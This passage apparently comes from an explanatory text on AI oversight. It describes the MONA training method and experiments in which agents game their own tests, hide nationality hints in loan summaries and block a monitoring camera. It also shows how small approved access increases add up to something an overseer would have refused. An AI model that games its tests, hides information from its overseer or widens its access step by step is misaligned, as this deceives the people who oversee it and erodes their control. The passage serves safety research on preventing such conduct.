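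Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method at Google DeepMind that removes the incentive to set up such plans. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In state $s_i$, the two kinds of training favour the action $a_i$ that maximises

$$\text{ordinary: } r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right] \qquad\quad \text{MONA: } r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

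In the first formula, $r$ is the reward for one step, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. In the second, $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. An agent trained with MONA can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. The overseer has to predict an action's value without observing its results.

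Suppose an agent has to copy a database. It first writes a test for the copy, then makes the copy. The test can compare every record or just count the records. The overseer rates the full comparison 0.9 and the count 0.8, because a count also looks like a sensible test. In the second step, the agent can copy the records carefully or fill the new database with the right number of blank records, which is faster. The reward for this step depends on whether the copy passes the agent's own test and how quickly the agent makes it.

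| First step | Second step | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full comparison | Careful copy | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Full comparison | Blank records | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Count | Careful copy | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Count | Blank records | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

With $\gamma = 1$, ordinary training favours the last row. The agent earns 0.1 less for the count than for the full comparison, but can then earn 0.4 more in the second step. To prevent this, the overseer would have to rate the count more than 0.4 below the full comparison, which would probably require suspecting the trick. Under MONA, the agent's first choice depends only on the first-step rewards, so it writes the full comparison for 0.9 rather than the count for 0.8. It then makes a careful copy, which earns 0.6 rather than 0.

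MONA only removes the agent's reason for choosing the count in order to cheat later. If the agent had written the count for some other reason, it would still cheat in the second step by filling the database with blank records, because that earns 1.0 instead of 0.6.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that, at each step, an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to influence only the current state and that step's rewards, while an ordinary agent also has an incentive to influence every later state and reward. The current step's rewards include the overseer's approval, so a MONA agent may still learn to make an action look better than it is.

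### The programming experiment

In their main experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, to solve short programming problems in two steps:

1. The agent reads a problem and writes ten tests for a solution. A fixed copy of the model gives each test 1 point if its input is valid and its expected answer is correct, 0.3 if only one of these is true, and 0 if neither is. The average counts for a tenth as much as the reward for the code.
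2. The agent writes the code. Its reward is the share of its own tests that the code passes, minus 0.002 for each character.

The first reward does not measure whether the tests cover the problem. An agent can therefore earn the full reward by writing ten copies of one correct test, and can then pass those tests with code that works in only one case.

The researchers used 1,149 problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times with different random seeds. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in that ordinary training also credited the first step with the reward from the second. To measure how well the code worked, the researchers ran it on tests that did not affect the rewards.

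Google had already trained the model heavily on similar problems, so the researchers told it that it was a "bad programmer" and should write incorrect solutions. This left room for the model to improve during training, but also made the experiment less like ordinary training.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents made fewer obvious mistakes, but the ordinary agent already tended to write narrower tests than the MONA agent. One problem was to write code that capitalises the first and last letter of every word in a text. The ordinary agent tested it only on single words and an empty text, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences.

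After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was clearly cheating. On a problem that required sorting a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Leaving out the sort made the code eight characters shorter, which increased the reward by 0.016. Later in training, the agent often wrote code that returned a fixed answer. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list, and its performance kept improving throughout training.

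The ordinary agent ended up with the higher reward, but its code did worse on the separate tests. Both agents tried the trick during training, so the MONA agent hadn't simply failed to discover it. However, the MONA agent's reward didn't encourage it to write varied tests. The agent probably kept writing them because the original model already did and the training gave it no reason to stop. An agent that starts with worse habits might keep those instead.

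### Hidden hints and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues found the same pattern in two other environments. In one, a language model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made each decision from its own summary. The researchers designed the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without using nationality.

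In the other environment, a small grid, an agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the task when it detects this. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, while the MONA agent pushed in just one. MONA also worked when the researchers started with an agent that always cheated, so it can remove a bad habit if the approval is good enough. In that test, the approval came from a perfect calculation.

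The method fails if approval of a step depends on the step's actual outcome. In one version of the loan task, the researchers gave the agent's summary to a fixed copy of the model and based their approval on whether the copy made the "right" decision. The agent went back to hiding hints about nationality in the summary, because they helped the copy too.

This makes it harder to combine MONA with STRATUS and Cordon, which judge an agent's work partly by its results. These systems can still judge results at a gate, which only blocks or reverses the agent's actions. But if developers also train the agent on the gate's decisions, they may bring back the incentive that MONA removes.

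### What the agent can still do wrong

MONA doesn't prevent misconduct within a single step. In a blog post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe agents that wrote code with a separate line for each test, giving the expected answer. The penalty for long code made this a poor strategy.

Designers must therefore choose steps small enough that no single step can do unacceptable harm. This is difficult for an agent with a command line, as the PocketOS agent's single request showed. MONA could discourage an agent from searching for a password in order to delete something later, but an overseer would have to recognise the danger to mark down the deletion itself.

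MONA can also make agents less capable. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that baffled top players but later proved brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated the move badly, so an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended that developers monitor their current systems for reward hacking instead of using MONA, which they intended mainly for much more capable systems.

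The agent can still do better than its overseer. Suppose the approval for each action equals the reward an expert would collect by taking over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent which perfectly maximises the MONA objective then does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because at every step it picks the best available action, which the expert might not have thought of. This partly answers the objection to Christiano's proposal, though a real overseer can only estimate what the expert would achieve.

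MONA does not guarantee that the agent will avoid cheating over several steps. A path that ends badly might look best to the overseer at every step. An agent might also have learned goals of its own and take a step now that commits it to pursuing them later. Training with MONA doesn't reward this, but it may not remove such goals.

The results also depend on where the approval comes from. Heath (2026) examined this in the camera environment in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. He first checked the original researchers' released data, in which the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and the MONA agent never did. He then replaced the perfect approval with two small classifiers, one predicting whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour and the other whether it belonged to cheating. He used the difference between their predictions as the approval.

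| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that rarely manages to do anything has little chance to cheat. Heath trained this agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. With more training, the agent might learn to do the task or to cheat.

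### When approved steps add up

Even a perfectly trained approval-directed agent can reach an unapprovable state if its overseer judges each step only against the one before. Suppose an agent manages the list of people who can open a company's financial records. Every week it proposes to add a few people, and the overseer accepts any increase of up to 5%, because that looks like normal growth. If $n_t$ is the number of people on the list after $t$ steps, the overseer enforces

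$$n_t \leq 1.05\,n_{t-1}, \quad \text{which guarantees only} \quad n_t \leq 1.05^t\,n_0.$$

A list of 100 people that grows by 5% a week reaches about 430 people in 30 weeks, since $1.05^{30} \approx 4.3$. An overseer who would have refused to add 330 people at once will have approved every weekly increase. This can happen without reward hacking, and even careful reviewers can miss it if their screen shows only the current week's change.

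The overseer does not know how long the list originally was. STRATUS avoids this kind of drift in severity by allowing no increase from one transaction to the next. Allowing even a small increase at each step would let severity drift again.

Heath gives a similar example from computer security. A system that detects intruders can raise the threshold for one alert after another to avoid false alarms. Each change is easy to defend, but eventually the system misses real attacks. Ordinary training could teach an agent to do this deliberately if it were rewarded for raising fewer alarms. MONA removes the incentive to plan this, but the agent may still reach the same result if the overseer approves each change.

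### An invariant fixed to the start

The remedy is to compare every state with the original one, or with the permission the overseer originally gave. For the access list, the overseer could require

$$n_t \leq 1.2\,n_0 \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Three increases of 5% bring the list to about 116% of its original length. A fourth would bring it to almost 122%, so a gate would refuse it, even if it looked reasonable by itself. The program that checks this only needs a record of $n_0$ that the agent can't edit, and doesn't have to judge whether the agent's reasons are good.

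A limit on length still isn't enough, because the agent can change who is on the list. If it replaces five of the 100 people each week, none of the original people may be left after 20 weeks, though the list is no longer than before. A better invariant limits the list to people whom the original permission covers. If $L_t$ is the set of people on the list and $P_0$ is the set covered by that permission, the condition is

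$$L_t \subseteq P_0 \quad \text{for every } t.$$

No series of small steps can get around this condition, because the agent's earlier changes don't affect $P_0$. The overseer should still judge individual steps, since the invariant can't catch a harm that nobody wrote into it, such as the agent removing the finance director from the list.

A fixed invariant causes problems when circumstances legitimately change. If the company hires 50 accountants who need the records, a limit of 120 people shuts out 30 of them until someone raises it. The original permission may also become too broad, because it still covers people who have left the company.

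Someone therefore has to be able to change the baseline, and this can bring the drift back. If the overseer resets $n_0$ to the current length whenever the list reaches its 20% limit, eight rounds of growth make it 4.3 times as long, because $1.2^8 \approx 4.3$. The overseer now makes far fewer decisions than with weekly approvals, and should be able to take more care with each. But the overseer needs to see the first list as well as the latest one, and an agent that seeks a new baseline shouldn't be able to approve it.

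The overseer can avoid many resets by describing the permission by role, such as "current members of the finance team", instead of by a number or a list of names. Accountants then get access when they join and lose it when they leave. But if the agent can edit the staff directory, it can give anyone access by adding them to the finance team, so someone else has to control the directory.
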